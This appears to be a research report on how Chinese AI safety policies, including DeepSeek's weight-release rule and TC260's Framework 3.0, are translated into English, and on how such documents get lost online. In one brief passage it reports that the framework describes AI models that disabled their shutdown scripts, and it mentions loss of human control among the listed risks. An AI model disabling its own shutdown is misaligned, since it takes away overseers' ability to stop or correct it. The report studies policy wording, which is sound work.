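| Faisal | "May not proceed unless" … | "Internally documented" | Close translation |
| ChinaTechNews | Only if … | "Documented" | English paraphrase |

Reuters reported that downloads may not proceed unless the assessment documents a margin of safety, which keeps the form of the Chinese rule. Yicai Global's version has the same logic, though it looks more permissive because it begins with permission. "You may not enter unless you have a ticket" and "you may enter only if you have a ticket" both make a ticket necessary, but don't guarantee entry to everyone who has one. Likewise, an L3 model with a safety margin still needs the committee's approval.

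Liu had already changed "unless" to "only" in Chinese, with *zhiyou … cai keyi* (只有……才可以), "only if … can", and Yicai Global's English article carries the same reporter's byline. "Sufficient" (*chongfen*, 充分) also comes from Liu's Chinese. The English adds "traceable" and "written", which make DeepSeek's record-keeping sound more rigorous than Liu's phrase, "make an internal record".

"Sufficient" is the hardest word to trace to DeepSeek. Cheng, ifeng and Faisal's quotation omit it, though they otherwise follow the shared wording most closely. Guancha and TechNode both include it, and a 12-page document could state the rule more than once in slightly different words. But a reporter could easily have added it. Cheng's article first gives the rule without "sufficient", then explains it as having enough room before the red line. Without the word, even a thin margin would satisfy the text. Even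 if DeepSeek did use it, someone would still have to decide how much margin is sufficient, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers.

"Internally" matters more for anyone who wants to check compliance. TechNode and ChinaTechNews both shorten "internally recorded" to "documented", which could suggest a document that outsiders can read. The Chinese text only requires DeepSeek to keep a record for itself. ChinaTechNews does note, near the end of its article, that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins for top-tier models.

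The sources also use different verbs for what the analysis does. It "concludes" in Cheng, "confirms" (*queren*, 确认) in ifeng, and "proves" (*zhengming*, 证明) in Guancha and Liu. ChinaTechNews also uses "proves". An estimate of how much risk a new model adds can support a conclusion but can hardly prove one, so "proves" implies a higher standard of evidence than DeepSeek seems to have set.

The most noticeable addition is in the summary of ifeng's page, a short description stored in the page's code for search engines and social media. It has *yuanze shang bude* (原则上不得), "in principle may not", where the article has the plain prohibition. The editor may have added "in principle" only to introduce the exception that follows in the same sentence. But a reader used to Chinese official language could infer that DeepSeek allows further exceptions, which neither the article nor the other accounts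 mention. Someone who saw only this summary in search results and machine-translated it could record a softer policy than the one DeepSeek published.

The reports also differ on what DeepSeek does when a model fails, though this difference has attracted less attention. Cheng reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek *jiang* (will) not go ahead with the release and *hui* (will) take one or more of a list of measures. In ifeng's version, the company *ke* (may) take measures such as suspending the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability. DeepSeek will therefore stop the release in Cheng's version and choose only what to do next, whereas stopping is one of the options in ifeng's. Both reports are in Chinese, so translating them accurately would not resolve the difference. Liu and Yicai Global support Cheng's version, so it is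 the safer one to use.

Faisal's article quotes the rule in wording close to the Chinese, but its opening says DeepSeek may withhold models "if they cross its 'red lines'". The L3 rule applies earlier than that. A model enters L3 when it matches the leading models in a risk area, and DeepSeek must then withhold its weights unless the analysis finds a margin, even if nobody has shown that the model crosses a red line. The restriction also covers only the weights, so DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website after a separate assessment.

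Of these accounts, only Faisal reports how DeepSeek describes the red lines themselves. DeepSeek calls them "prudential commitments" that it will update as expert opinion and international consensus develop. The prohibition is therefore firmly worded, but DeepSeek can still change the red lines it refers to.

### "Summary" and the name of the committee

Some Chinese headlines dropped the word *zhaiyao*, "summary", before any translation. 每日经济新闻 gave the full title in its article but left *zhaiyao* out of its headline, and so did ifeng. Liu's headline also drops "systemic". The document's own wording may have contributed to the loss of *zhaiyao*, because the passages that 每日经济新闻 reproduces refer to "this policy" (*ben zhengce*, 本政策), not "this summary".

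Beijing News more exactly calls the document a public summary of an internal framework. The full framework may therefore define an adequate margin, or allow exceptions to *bude* that the summary omits.

The committee's name, *rengong zhineng keji lunli weiyuanhui* (人工智能科技伦理委员会), includes *keji lunli* (科技伦理), or "science and technology ethics", a fixed term in Chinese regulation. ChinaTechNews keeps the whole phrase. Yicai Global uses "AI Technology Ethics Committee" in its article and "Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Committee" in its keywords. The shorter name reads well, but it makes the connection to the rules harder to see.

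China's 2023 trial measures on science and technology ethics review require organisations in fields such as medicine and AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures use *ying* for the minimum size, which is seven members. DeepSeek's minimum is also seven, so the number probably comes from the regulation. Yicai Global writes that DeepSeek's committee "must consist of at least seven members", but Liu's Chinese gives the number without a word for "must". The added "must" is accurate if DeepSeek set up the committee to comply with the measures.

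The measures also require members from outside the organisation. Press accounts of DeepSeek's committee list only internal teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu writes that the company "will invite" (*hui*) them, while Guancha writes that it "may invite" (*keyi*) them. Neither wording establishes that an outsider has a permanent seat.

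## Official, third-party and machine translations compared

English readers of DeepSeek's policy summary depended on journalists' wording. TC260, by contrast, publishes its own English versions. Geopolitechs notes that the Cyberspace Administration attached the full English text to its announcement of the first AI Safety Governance Framework, and a bilingual version to its announcement of the second. Version 3.0, from September 2026, has both languages in one file, with the English starting on page 49.

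### The official English of Framework 3.0

According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought together research institutes and companies to write version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The English half is for foreign readers. Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) calls it "clearly aimed for Western audiences".

Chapters and sections have the same numbers in both languages, so a reader who doubts an English heading can quickly find the Chinese one. TC260's translation also establishes the English terms. It uses "safety" in the title and for every *anquan* on the contents page.

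Running text is harder to keep consistent. In the official English of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, *anquan* is "security" in the slogan "development and security" but "safety" in the nearby phrase "AI safety risks". In version 3.0, both phrases appear in one long Chinese sentence.

Even the short headings on the contents page of TC260's version 3.0 show several kinds of mismatch.

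| Chinese | English headings | Effect on an English reader |
|---|---|---|
| *yansheng* (衍生), "arising from" | "Secondary" in section 2.3, "derivative" in section 3.3 | One group of risks looks like two |
| *yingdui cuoshi* (应对措施), "response measures" | "Countermeasures" in the title of chapter 3, "safeguards" in its sections | One kind of measure looks like two |
| *yuanze* (原则), "principles", and *zhunze* (准则), "norms" | "Principles" for both | Two Chinese terms look like one |
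| *yanfa* (研发), "research and development", and *jianshe* (建设), "building" | "Research and development" and "developing" | Developing a model and building a product on it sound alike |
| *huanjing* (环境), "environment" | "Mechanism", for the regulatory sandbox | The sandbox sounds more like a formal institution |

The first row matters most. Section 2.3 lists the risks that arise from AI's wider effects on society, and section 3.3 lists the responses to them. An English reader who searches for "derivative" will find the responses but may miss the risks. "Secondary" can also mean "less important", which *yansheng* does not. The introduction to chapter 2 includes AI breaking away from human control among these risks, so readers of the English heading could think TC260 considers it a minor concern.

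Translating *yingdui cuoshi* as "safeguards" can mislead readers, because American frameworks usually tie safeguards to a level of risk, while the Chinese term is much broader and implies no such link. Using one English word for *yuanze* and *zhunze* is less of a problem, since Chinese speakers also mix the two. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, used *yuanze* for the "principles" of trustworthy AI in a television interview, while TC260's appendix uses *zhunze*.

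The English can also add a logical connection. The heading of principle 1.1, *baorong shenshen, quebao anquan* (包容审慎、确保安全), puts the phrases "be tolerant and prudent" and "ensure safety" side by side. The official English, "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", makes tolerance a way of achieving safety. In the Chinese text below the heading, the purpose of tolerance is to benefit innovation. TC260 wants to give new technology room for mistakes, and it treats safety as a separate limit on that freedom.

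Sentences with no modal verb in Chinese deserve particular attention when checking a translation for softened verbs. Principle 1.5 ends with *quebao* (确保, "ensure"), followed by the demand that AI always remain under human control. This clause contains no *ying* or *bixu* and doesn't say who must ensure this. A bare "ensure" is the closest translation, because "developers must ensure" adds both a duty and someone to carry it out, while "should ensure" adds a recommendation.

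Small errors also affect searches. The contents page misspells "management" as "managment" in the heading of section 4.4, so a search for "safety management" will miss that heading.

### One sentence in four strengths

The sentence about self-improving AI in the preface to version 3.0 could be translated closely as: "AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, with models and algorithms learning and optimising autonomously and recursively improving themselves. Whether the speed and direction of technological change will exceed what humans can foresee and control calls for attention and vigilance."

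The Korea Times, which published Thorbecke's column, gives the sentence in three different strengths on a single web page:

- The summary at the top reports a warning that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend. This is weaker than the Chinese, in which AI has already shown it.
- The "Key Facts" box has a trend that "could exceed human control". This is stronger, because TC260 asks whether something will happen and does not predict it.
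- The column itself keeps both the present trend and the open question. It still simplifies the second part, where the Chinese refers to the speed and direction of technological change and to what humans can foresee as well as control.

Thorbecke's paraphrase is the most accurate of the three, but it leaves out *ziwo digui tisheng* (自我递归提升), "recursive self-improvement". In the next paragraph of the column, Thorbecke introduces recursive self-improvement as a separate topic and cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that Chinese work on it is easy to overlook because researchers in China use different terms. In this case, the Chinese term is almost a literal match for the English one, and it appears in the sentence that the column quotes.

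### Copies of an official translation

Readers often find an official translation in a copy published by another organization. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted the English text of version 1.0 with a disclaimer that TC260 had supplied the text and that SESEC was not liable for errors in it. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, calls its copy of the same text unofficial, refers readers to the original, and warns that its plain-text format may omit footnotes and tables.

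Such omissions could matter a good deal for version 3.0, because TC260 put its account of models that disabled their shutdown scripts in a box outside the numbered text. A plain-text copy could omit the passage an American reader would most want to compare.

### The two names of CnAISDA

An organisation's official English name may not be a literal translation of its Chinese name. The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

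The Carnegie Endowment paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives both names and describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. That description fits the Chinese "network" better than "Association", which sounds like a new body with its own staff.

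The English name might also lead readers to expect something like the British and American institutes, which test models. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing. Several of its members run their own safety tests. Singer and colleagues suggest that one member, an industrial research centre with little connection to AI, may be there to represent the development side. That suggestion is tentative, and the order of two nouns in a name is much weaker evidence of the founders' priorities.

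An English text should use an organisation's official English name and give the Chinese name beside it once. Readers may mistake a new translation of the Chinese name for the name of a second organisation.

### Research centres: CSET, DigiChina and Concordia AI

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translates complete Chinese documents for people who work on American policy. One example is its translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The first page gives the title and author in both languages, links to the Chinese source and an archived copy, and the dates of the original and the translation. It also names the translation company, Etcetera Language Group, and the editor, Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations.

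These details let a reader check the English even if the Chinese page disappears. CSET also puts Chinese characters beside difficult terms and uses footnotes to explain some of its choices, such as "safety" where TC260's own English title has "security". In its header for MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), CSET explains that one of the issuing bodies, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration.

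Even careful translations can be inconsistent. CSET's translation of the 2023 draft renders *xunlian yuliao* (训练语料) as "training data" in the definition but uses "training corpus" in the rules that follow. A reader could take these for two different things.

The verbs also vary. Most duties in the draft use "shall" or "must". For a service suitable for children, "it is necessary to" take certain measures, while the provider of an unsuitable service "should" take measures to keep children out. A recommendation about intellectual property uses "it is best to". The "should" probably translates *ying*, which would make it a requirement, but in English it could be read as either a duty or advice.

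CSET's summaries need more caution than its translations. CSET (2025) wrote in a December overview of Chinese standards for generative AI that the standards "mandate" labelling and sampling, then called them "guidelines" in the next sentence. "Mandate" on its own is too strong for GB/T standards, which are voluntary.

The main weakness is delay. The overview and the headers of the translations give these dates:

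| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft basic requirements for generative AI | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Revised version, as a technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft national standard on the same subject | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Over 6 months |
| Guidelines on AI standardisation | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
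| Draft standard on data annotation | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | Almost 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |

CSET published the last two translations about six months after China finalised both standards. It translated drafts because it had not found a public copy of either final text. A reader who noticed only the translation date could mistake an old draft for the current rules.

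DigiChina, a project at Stanford, has often translated only selected passages. Its 2019 version of CAICT's white paper on *rengong zhineng anquan* skips from the first chapter to the recommendations in the fifth. DigiChina marks the cuts and links to the complete Chinese text, which may well cover topics missing from the excerpts.

DigiChina sometimes prints a second translation in brackets, as in one heading's "Indigenous [or "Independent"] Innovation". This makes the sentence clumsier, but lets the reader see that the Chinese supports both words. The translators did not do the same for *anquan*. They wrote that AI could be useful in "cybersecurity and public security", and in the next paragraph in "cybersecurity and public safety". The Chinese is almost certainly *gonggong anquan* both times. An American reader might associate "public security" with the police and "public safety" with fire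 brigades and food inspectors.

Concordia AI's newsletter summarises new Chinese documents in English and comments on them, usually without translating them in full. It is therefore faster than CSET and more useful for finding out that a document exists. In its longer reports, Concordia also quotes short phrases with the Chinese characters and section number, so readers can trace them easily. But a summary mixes the document's wording with Concordia's own, so only the quotations are suitable for comparing terms.

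Concordia AI co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so its English wording for that document has an author's authority, whereas for TC260 documents it is a third-party translator.

### News reports and law firms

News outlets and law firms translate for readers who want the main points quickly. They often make their own translation of a title that already has an official English version. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's briefing, used "Security" eleven weeks after TC260 had published its English text with "Safety". The briefing also gives the Chinese title, so readers can identify the document.

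Other sources use both "safety" and "security". DataGuidance, a legal news service, refers to "AI safety risks" and then calls version 1.0 the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, uses the official title of version 2.0 but links to a report on a "security governance framework". A reader could easily conclude that China has one framework for safety and another for security.

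A change of meaning is harder to spot than a change of title. Two days after the release of version 3.0, China Daily published English excerpts from the television interview with Wen in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Canadian site 华侨网 carried the Chinese text in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China Daily is state-owned, but its version is a third-party translation because it did not write the framework or conduct the interview.

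| Chinese interview | China Daily's English | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can use the framework as a ruler to measure companies | "Regulators may follow this guideline" | Regulators follow the framework instead of measuring companies by it |
| Companies first have to meet it themselves | Omitted | The expectation of companies is gone |
| The framework specifies prohibited acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models | Omitted | The mention of red lines is gone |
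| *gongyinglian anquan* (供应链安全) | "Supply chain safety" | The usual English is "supply chain security" |

Both versions make clear that the framework is not mandatory. China Daily also keeps the points that the framework serves as a "benchmark" and that companies can win users' trust by adopting it. But Wen's warning that companies should expect regulators to judge them by it is much weaker in English. That warning is probably the most important part of the interview for someone comparing the force of Chinese and American rules.

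The interviewer made the remark about red lines, and Wen did not respond to it. China Daily removed the questions and ran the rest together as one statement, so the half of the remark it kept, about open-source and supply chain management, appears to be Wen's. A reader of the English version would have no reason to look in the framework for red lines on open-source models.

Translating every *anquan* as "safety" is consistent, but it produces mistakes such as "supply chain safety", which suggests faulty or dangerous products. The entry on supply chain risk in Framework 3.0 is about countries that use export controls to cut off chips, software and services.

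China Daily's introduction also states that "the Chinese government" issued the framework, which makes a standards committee's advice sound like government policy.

### Machine translation

Anyone can make a machine translation within minutes of a document's release, usually for their own use. For most Chinese company documents, it is the only complete English version a reader will get. Current language models write fluent English and seldom produce phrases as awkward as the "uncontrolled risks" in TC260's official version 2.0, but a wrong word is harder to notice in a fluent sentence.

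*China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, still contains the line "ChatGPT said:" above its text. It calls the document the "AI Security Governance Framework" and, in the next paragraph, the "Framework for Security Governance of Artificial Intelligence", neither of which is TC260's title. It also describes voluntary guidance as a "set of rules". ChatGPT may have been summarising an English source instead of translating a Chinese one, so the item is better evidence of poor checking than of poor translation.

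Cowhig (2026), who runs a translation blog, handled similar material more carefully in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, labelling a long passage as ChatGPT's work. Where the passage covers the government's May 2026 document on AI agents, it gives 运行失控 beside the English "loss of control during operation". Reuters had translated the same term as "operational loss of control". The characters let a reader see that both phrases refer to the same risk.

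These isolated examples do not establish an error rate for machine translations of AI policy. General translation scores would not provide one either, because a test that marks sentences one at a time can accept "safety" in one sentence and "security" in the next, since both are correct translations of *anquan*. A study could measure this inconsistency by having several models translate whole policy documents more than once and counting how often a single Chinese term was translated into different English words.

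The inconsistency arises because a language model builds its translation one word or part of a word at a time, and the surrounding text influences each choice. Its earlier choices make the same word more likely later, but they do not guarantee it. If software splits a long document and translates the parts separately, the model's input may not include its earlier choices.

A model could easily translate one phrase in Framework 3.0 inconsistently. *Anquan dixian* (安全底线), the minimum level of safety or security that must be maintained, appears in principles 1.1 and 1.5. In principle 1.1, the same sentence mentions national security, while in principle 1.5 the neighbouring words are about misuse and human control of AI. Influenced by those words, a model might write "security baseline" in the first principle and "safety baseline" in the second.

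The Chinese has one phrase and doesn't distinguish security from safety, but an English reader would now see two baselines. Because many American developers treat security and safety separately, the reader might put the first baseline in a table's security column and the second in its safety column, and conclude that TC260 separates them too.

A user can reduce the problem by giving the model a list of terms and asking it to keep the Chinese in brackets. The list should contain whole compounds, because an instruction to translate *anquan* as "safety" everywhere could turn *guojia anquan* into "national safety".

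### Which version governs

If an English edition of a Chinese law or national standard differs from the Chinese text, the Chinese text prevails. Framework 3.0 is not binding in either language, but the Chinese text is the safer guide to what TC260 meant because Chinese institutes and companies wrote the framework. The official English is still useful as evidence of how TC260 wants foreigners to read a term.

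Third-party and machine translations are never authoritative, so a dispute about what a rule means has to be settled using the Chinese text, however good CSET's translation is.

Some documents, such as the 2023 IDAIS statement, have no obvious original. Where its English version has "should" and its Chinese version has "must", the Chinese is not more authoritative just because it is Chinese. A comparison should quote both, unless the signatories have specified which version they agreed to.

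### A short checking procedure

Most documents need this check only for the few terms on which a comparison depends.

1. Find the source text. Use the issuing body's own copy if possible, and make sure that it is the same version as the translation. A draft, an excerpt or a press report is a different text. Earlier official translations can help, since SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 2.0 kept the overall structure of version 1.0.
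2. Align the key terms. Search the Chinese for every use of a term and write down the English each time. Then search for each English word and write down the Chinese. The first search would show that *yansheng* is both "secondary" and "derivative", and the second that "principles" is both *yuanze* and *zhunze*.
3. Back-translate the important sentences. Ask someone who has not seen the original, or a different model from the one that made the translation, to put the English back into Chinese. Compare the result with the source.
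4. Record the choice. Note the Chinese characters, where they appear, the English chosen, the alternatives, and who or what made the translation.

Back-translation is good at catching changes in strength. For example, if "a trend that could exceed human control" is translated back into Chinese, *huifou* (会否), "whether it will", will be missing, which shows that the English turned a question into a warning. Back-translation can't catch the most common problem with *anquan*, because "safety" and "security" both translate back to the same Chinese word, so only the second step will catch it.

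A record for the risks in chapter 2 of Framework 3.0 could be as short as "衍生, sections 2.3 and 3.3; 'derivative' used throughout; official English also has 'secondary'; one category." A reader who prefers "secondary" can then use it instead without wondering whether the two words refer to different categories.

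## Where the documents are published, and how they get lost

Checking a translation requires the Chinese text, and finding that text is often the harder task. Chinese organisations publish AI safety documents through at least seven channels, and outside search engines cover some of them badly. Documents also disappear, as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy summary reportedly did within about a day.

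| Channel | Who can find it | Usual language | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company website or transparency centre | Anyone, if they know where to look | Chinese, sometimes with an English page | Until the company changes or removes it |
| Model card on Hugging Face or GitHub | Anyone abroad; China's firewall blocks Hugging Face | English, often with a Chinese version | Edits leave a history, but the owner can delete everything |
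| Technical report on arXiv | Anyone | English | Permanently, in every version |
| WeChat public account | Mainly WeChat users | Chinese | Until the account or Tencent deletes it |
| Standards body's website | People who search in Chinese | Chinese, with a few official English texts | Uncertain, especially for drafts |
| Conference launch | Those present, and readers of the press | Chinese and English | The text may come later, or not at all |
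| Stock-exchange filing | Anyone who knows the company's registered name | Chinese and English in Hong Kong | For years, on the exchange's website |

### What each channel keeps

A company can rewrite a page on its own website without leaving any trace of the earlier text. Changes are easier to trace on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites for sharing models and code, because both use Git, software that records each edit and its date. DeepSeek has promised to include risk statements in its model cards, so there may be a better record of how it applies its policy than of the policy itself, which is on its own website.

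The date of a page's last edit can also suggest when a project stopped. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding followed up on three Chinese safety benchmarks in *Abandoned?*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. The GitHub page for SuperCLUE-Safety had last changed in January 2024, and the one for Flames, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, in December 2023. CAICT was still publishing quarterly results for the third, though its latest round covered only invented facts. Ding warned that he might have missed something, and the SuperCLUE group had in fact released a separate security benchmark in December 2024, under another name and with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A group may continue its work elsewhere after a project's page stops changing.

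Technical reports are the most durable. The preprint site arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, and earlier versions stay available even if the authors withdraw the paper. But safety results can be in unexpected places. DeepSeek put a safety report on its R1 model in the supplementary information to a 2025 article in *Nature*, so someone who read only the article or the model card would miss it. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on how much they disclose, cites the supplement.

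TC260 posts its frameworks and drafts on its own website. The final texts of national standards are supposed to appear on a separate government platform, but CSET found no public copy of two of them. Related documents are also not always updated together. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards it would write to implement its first AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 2.0 of the framework that September, but in spring 2026 Concordia AI noted that the plan had not been updated to match. A reader who finds both could easily assume the plan goes with version 2.0.

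Conferences bring many announcements at once. The World AI Conference (WAIC) takes place in Shanghai each July, and Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk monitoring platform there on 19 July 2026. The text of a speech can take months to appear. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University warned of rising risks from chemical and biological misuse, and the text came out in March 2026. Until then, anyone who had missed the lecture would have had to rely on other people's accounts.

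Stock-exchange filings are a newer source. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange publishes companies' prospectuses and annual reports in English and Chinese. Zhipu files as Knowledge Atlas Technology, so a search for "Zhipu" or "Z.ai" may miss its documents. Safety information is most likely to appear in the sections on risk factors and regulation, and in the annual environmental, social and governance report. Both companies' filings still need to be checked for safety content, so it would be premature to say that either company has published nothing. A risk factor is a weak safety disclosure because it warns investors about what could go wrong without committing the company to a test or a threshold.

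### WeChat as a record

WeChat is a messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, with about 1.3 billion users. Companies, ministries and bloggers publish articles through its public accounts. An article there can reach a huge audience in China yet be very hard for a foreign researcher to find.

The main obstacle is searching for documents on WeChat. In 2021 Reuters found articles from WeChat's public accounts in Google and Bing results. Previously, only Tencent's own search engine, Sogou, had covered them, NDTV reported. Tencent said that a technical upgrade had accidentally changed its "robots protocol", the instructions that tell search engines which pages to skip, and that it had fixed the mistake. Deng wrote in *Tencent fixes WeChat bug that exposed some social media content to Google* that there were about 20 million public accounts and that users could find their content only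 by searching inside the app. Even Baidu, China's largest search engine, could not search it at the time, according to TMTPost. Coverage may have changed in the five years since.

Searching inside WeChat requires an account. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report by the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that new users had to name an existing user who could verify them. People with no contacts on WeChat could get past this step only by paying an intermediary. Bellingcat's *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023) adds that the mainland versions of many Chinese platforms require a Chinese phone number, which is tied to the owner's real identity. Anyone who has the link to a WeChat article can usually open it in an ordinary browser, so the main difficulty is learning that the article exists.

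Both Tencent and the account that posted an article can delete it, and then only someone who saved a copy can show that it existed. For *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, a study for the Citizen Lab in Toronto, Jason Q. Ng (2015) downloaded more than 36,000 posts from public accounts between June 2014 and March 2015, then tracked which ones WeChat removed.

FreeWeChat, a website run by the anti-censorship group GreatFire, does something similar continuously. It saves posts that contain politically sensitive words and later marks the missing ones as "censored" or "user deleted". That distinction would be valuable for company documents because it would show whether a company withdrew its own policy or the platform censored it. But FreeWeChat looks for words such as "Tiananmen" and "Taiwan", so its collection of more than 700,000 censored posts is unlikely to include many announcements about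 model testing.

The collection is also fragile. Index on Censorship's *China media giant Tencent gags anti-censorship website FreeWeChat* (2025) reports that a firm acting for Tencent complained to FreeWeChat's American hosting company in June 2025 that the site infringed Tencent's trademark. On 28 November the host gave 30 days' notice to GreatFire, which moved the site to another provider.

General web archives can also miss WeChat articles, because they find many pages by following links and the open web contains few links to WeChat articles. Images in an article load only as the reader scrolls, so an automatic copy may keep the text but lose the images. That would be serious if a company had posted its policy as a series of images. These are reasons to expect gaps in the archives, but they don't show how large the gaps are.

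On 22 May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan posted an essay on WeChat about how much of the early Chinese internet had disappeared. The Star's *As China’s Internet disappears, ‘we lose parts of our collective memory’* (2024) reports that censors soon removed it. China Media Project has published an English translation. If a translated AI policy were deleted in the same way, English readers could still quote the translation, but they would need a saved copy of the Chinese to check any of its terms.

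### DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure in English

DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure about its training, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, is an example of a Chinese company publishing a substantial safety-related text in English. DeepSeek's English privacy policy refers readers to it, which is useful because few people would look there for safety information. Its text gives no date or version number, so anyone who cites it should record the day they read it.

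The disclosure divides risks into those from immature technology and those from misuse. It lists internal risk management, safety assessments and red-teaming among the company's precautions, but gives no test results and sets no thresholds, so it is closer to an explanation for users than to a frontier safety framework.

It is harder to establish whether the Chinese version contains more than the English. Chow's news report includes a line about prioritising AI security that is not in the English text. The translators may have left it out, or it could equally come from a separate Chinese notice that DeepSeek issued at the same time, in which case the two versions may match.

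Copying can also create differences between the Chinese and English texts. DeepSeek's English disclosure introduces "the following two categories of data" for the first stage of training, but some plain-text copies omit the list that follows. Stanford CRFM quotes both items: public information from the internet and data licensed from other companies. Someone who compared a faulty English copy with the Chinese could wrongly accuse DeepSeek of hiding its data sources from foreigners. A fair comparison needs both texts as DeepSeek displayed them, saved on the same day.

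The English disclosure also describes a more open company than the newer Chinese policy does. In the disclosure, DeepSeek says it releases "all model weights" and publishes "comprehensive technical reports for each model". The Chinese policy, from December 2026, allows DeepSeek to withhold the weights of its most capable models and promises technical reports only "where appropriate". A reader who knew only the English text would put the wrong release policy in a comparison table, even if the translation were perfect.

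### Reaching Chinese websites from abroad

Some Chinese websites do not open from other countries. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested all 13,508 official government websites in November 2025. The requests went through home internet connections in 14 places so that they would look like ordinary visits. Each site had three chances to respond within 15 seconds.

| Test location | Sites that loaded normally |
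|---|---|
| Shanghai | 91.3% |
| Hong Kong | 66.4% |
| Taiwan | 64.9% |
| South Africa | 49.7% |
| Netherlands | 46.7% |

The other foreign locations fell between South Africa and the Netherlands. Most foreign readers therefore could not reach more than half of the sites, but deliberate blocking explains only a minority of the failures. Roughly 10 per cent of sites blocked foreign visitors. Most of these rejected the request at the server, and others stopped foreign computers from looking up the site's address. Another 38 to 40 per cent of requests timed out. When Brussee traced one of these requests, it entered China quickly but then passed back and forth between Chinese routers until it failed, which looks more like poor infrastructure than policy.

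A website may block foreign readers from only one of its language versions. The Supreme People's Court has blocked foreign access to the Chinese version of its website since September 2023. If a standards body did the same, foreign readers could open its English pages but not the Chinese text they would need to check them against.

Brussee connects the blocking to *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), which Chinese officials understand more broadly than most foreigners do. For them it includes stopping foreign researchers from collecting and combining scattered public information. Brussee calls the evidence for this motive circumstantial. Local officials also have little reason to keep their sites accessible from abroad, because the central government's inspections do not test for it.

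The overall figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of reaching AI safety documents. Most of the websites it covers belong to provinces, cities and counties, and only 63 to national and ministerial bodies. An earlier MERICS study, which Brussee co-wrote, tested the most visited sites instead. On average, 74 per cent of links to 517 government websites worked from abroad, compared with 90.7 per cent for commercial websites. A developer's website is more like a commercial one, although MERICS did not look at AI companies separately.

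Researchers use company databases to find a company's registered name, which they may need when a document lists MiniMax under the name Shanghai Xiyu. But one database, Qichacha, accepts only Chinese phone numbers, and another, Aiqicha, displays a notice that it does not support access from outside mainland China.

### Four ways to miss a document

The simplest way for a document to get lost is for its issuer to publish it only in Chinese. DeepSeek's December 2026 summary, which has no known English version, is the most important likely case. A document's title can also make it harder to find. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued advice on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster". Concordia AI translates the title as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The manual warned that the agent could spread misinformation, and its title passed a million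 views on the social network RedNote. An English speaker searching for "AI agent safety" would have had little chance of finding it.

This report has no confirmed case of a developer posting a safety document on WeChat but not on its own website. Such cases may well exist, but they are hard to prove because a researcher would need a saved copy of the WeChat article and evidence that the text was not on the company's website, including in its PDFs, at the time. The lobster manual may be a similar case from a ministry, since the Ministry of State Security often uses its WeChat account for public warnings, but it may also have published the manual elsewhere.

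The same summary contains a clearer example of removal. Guancha's before-and-after screenshots are good evidence that the page changed, but they don't show why. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, found a mistake in the file or reorganised its website. Guancha had to rely on copies from social media, but several news outlets published images of the original, which anyone with a saved PDF can compare against it. Beijing News, for example, printed the three-tier table and credited it to DeepSeek's website.

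Reposting had already made the document harder to trace. IT Home promised readers the document's address at the end of its article, but in the copy on the news portal Sina, the words "address as follows" lead only to a picture. Chinese news sites often repost each other's articles, so a reader who can't find the address in one copy can look for the first outlet to publish the story.

In July 2023, MERICS researchers tested 3,863 links to government policy documents from 2021, and 78 per cent still worked. Most of the others failed because the website was down or had changed its structure. For about 2 per cent of all the links, the website worked as before but the document was missing, which suggests that someone had removed it. The researchers did not check whether the documents were available elsewhere, so the share that was lost is probably smaller than 22 per cent.

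Replacement is harder to notice than removal because the reader still finds a document. MERICS describes three local governments in Xinjiang that took down reports containing population data after foreign researchers had used the figures, then put them back without the sensitive parts. A company could change a threshold in its AI safety policy in the same way, and readers could detect the change only by comparing the policy with an earlier copy.

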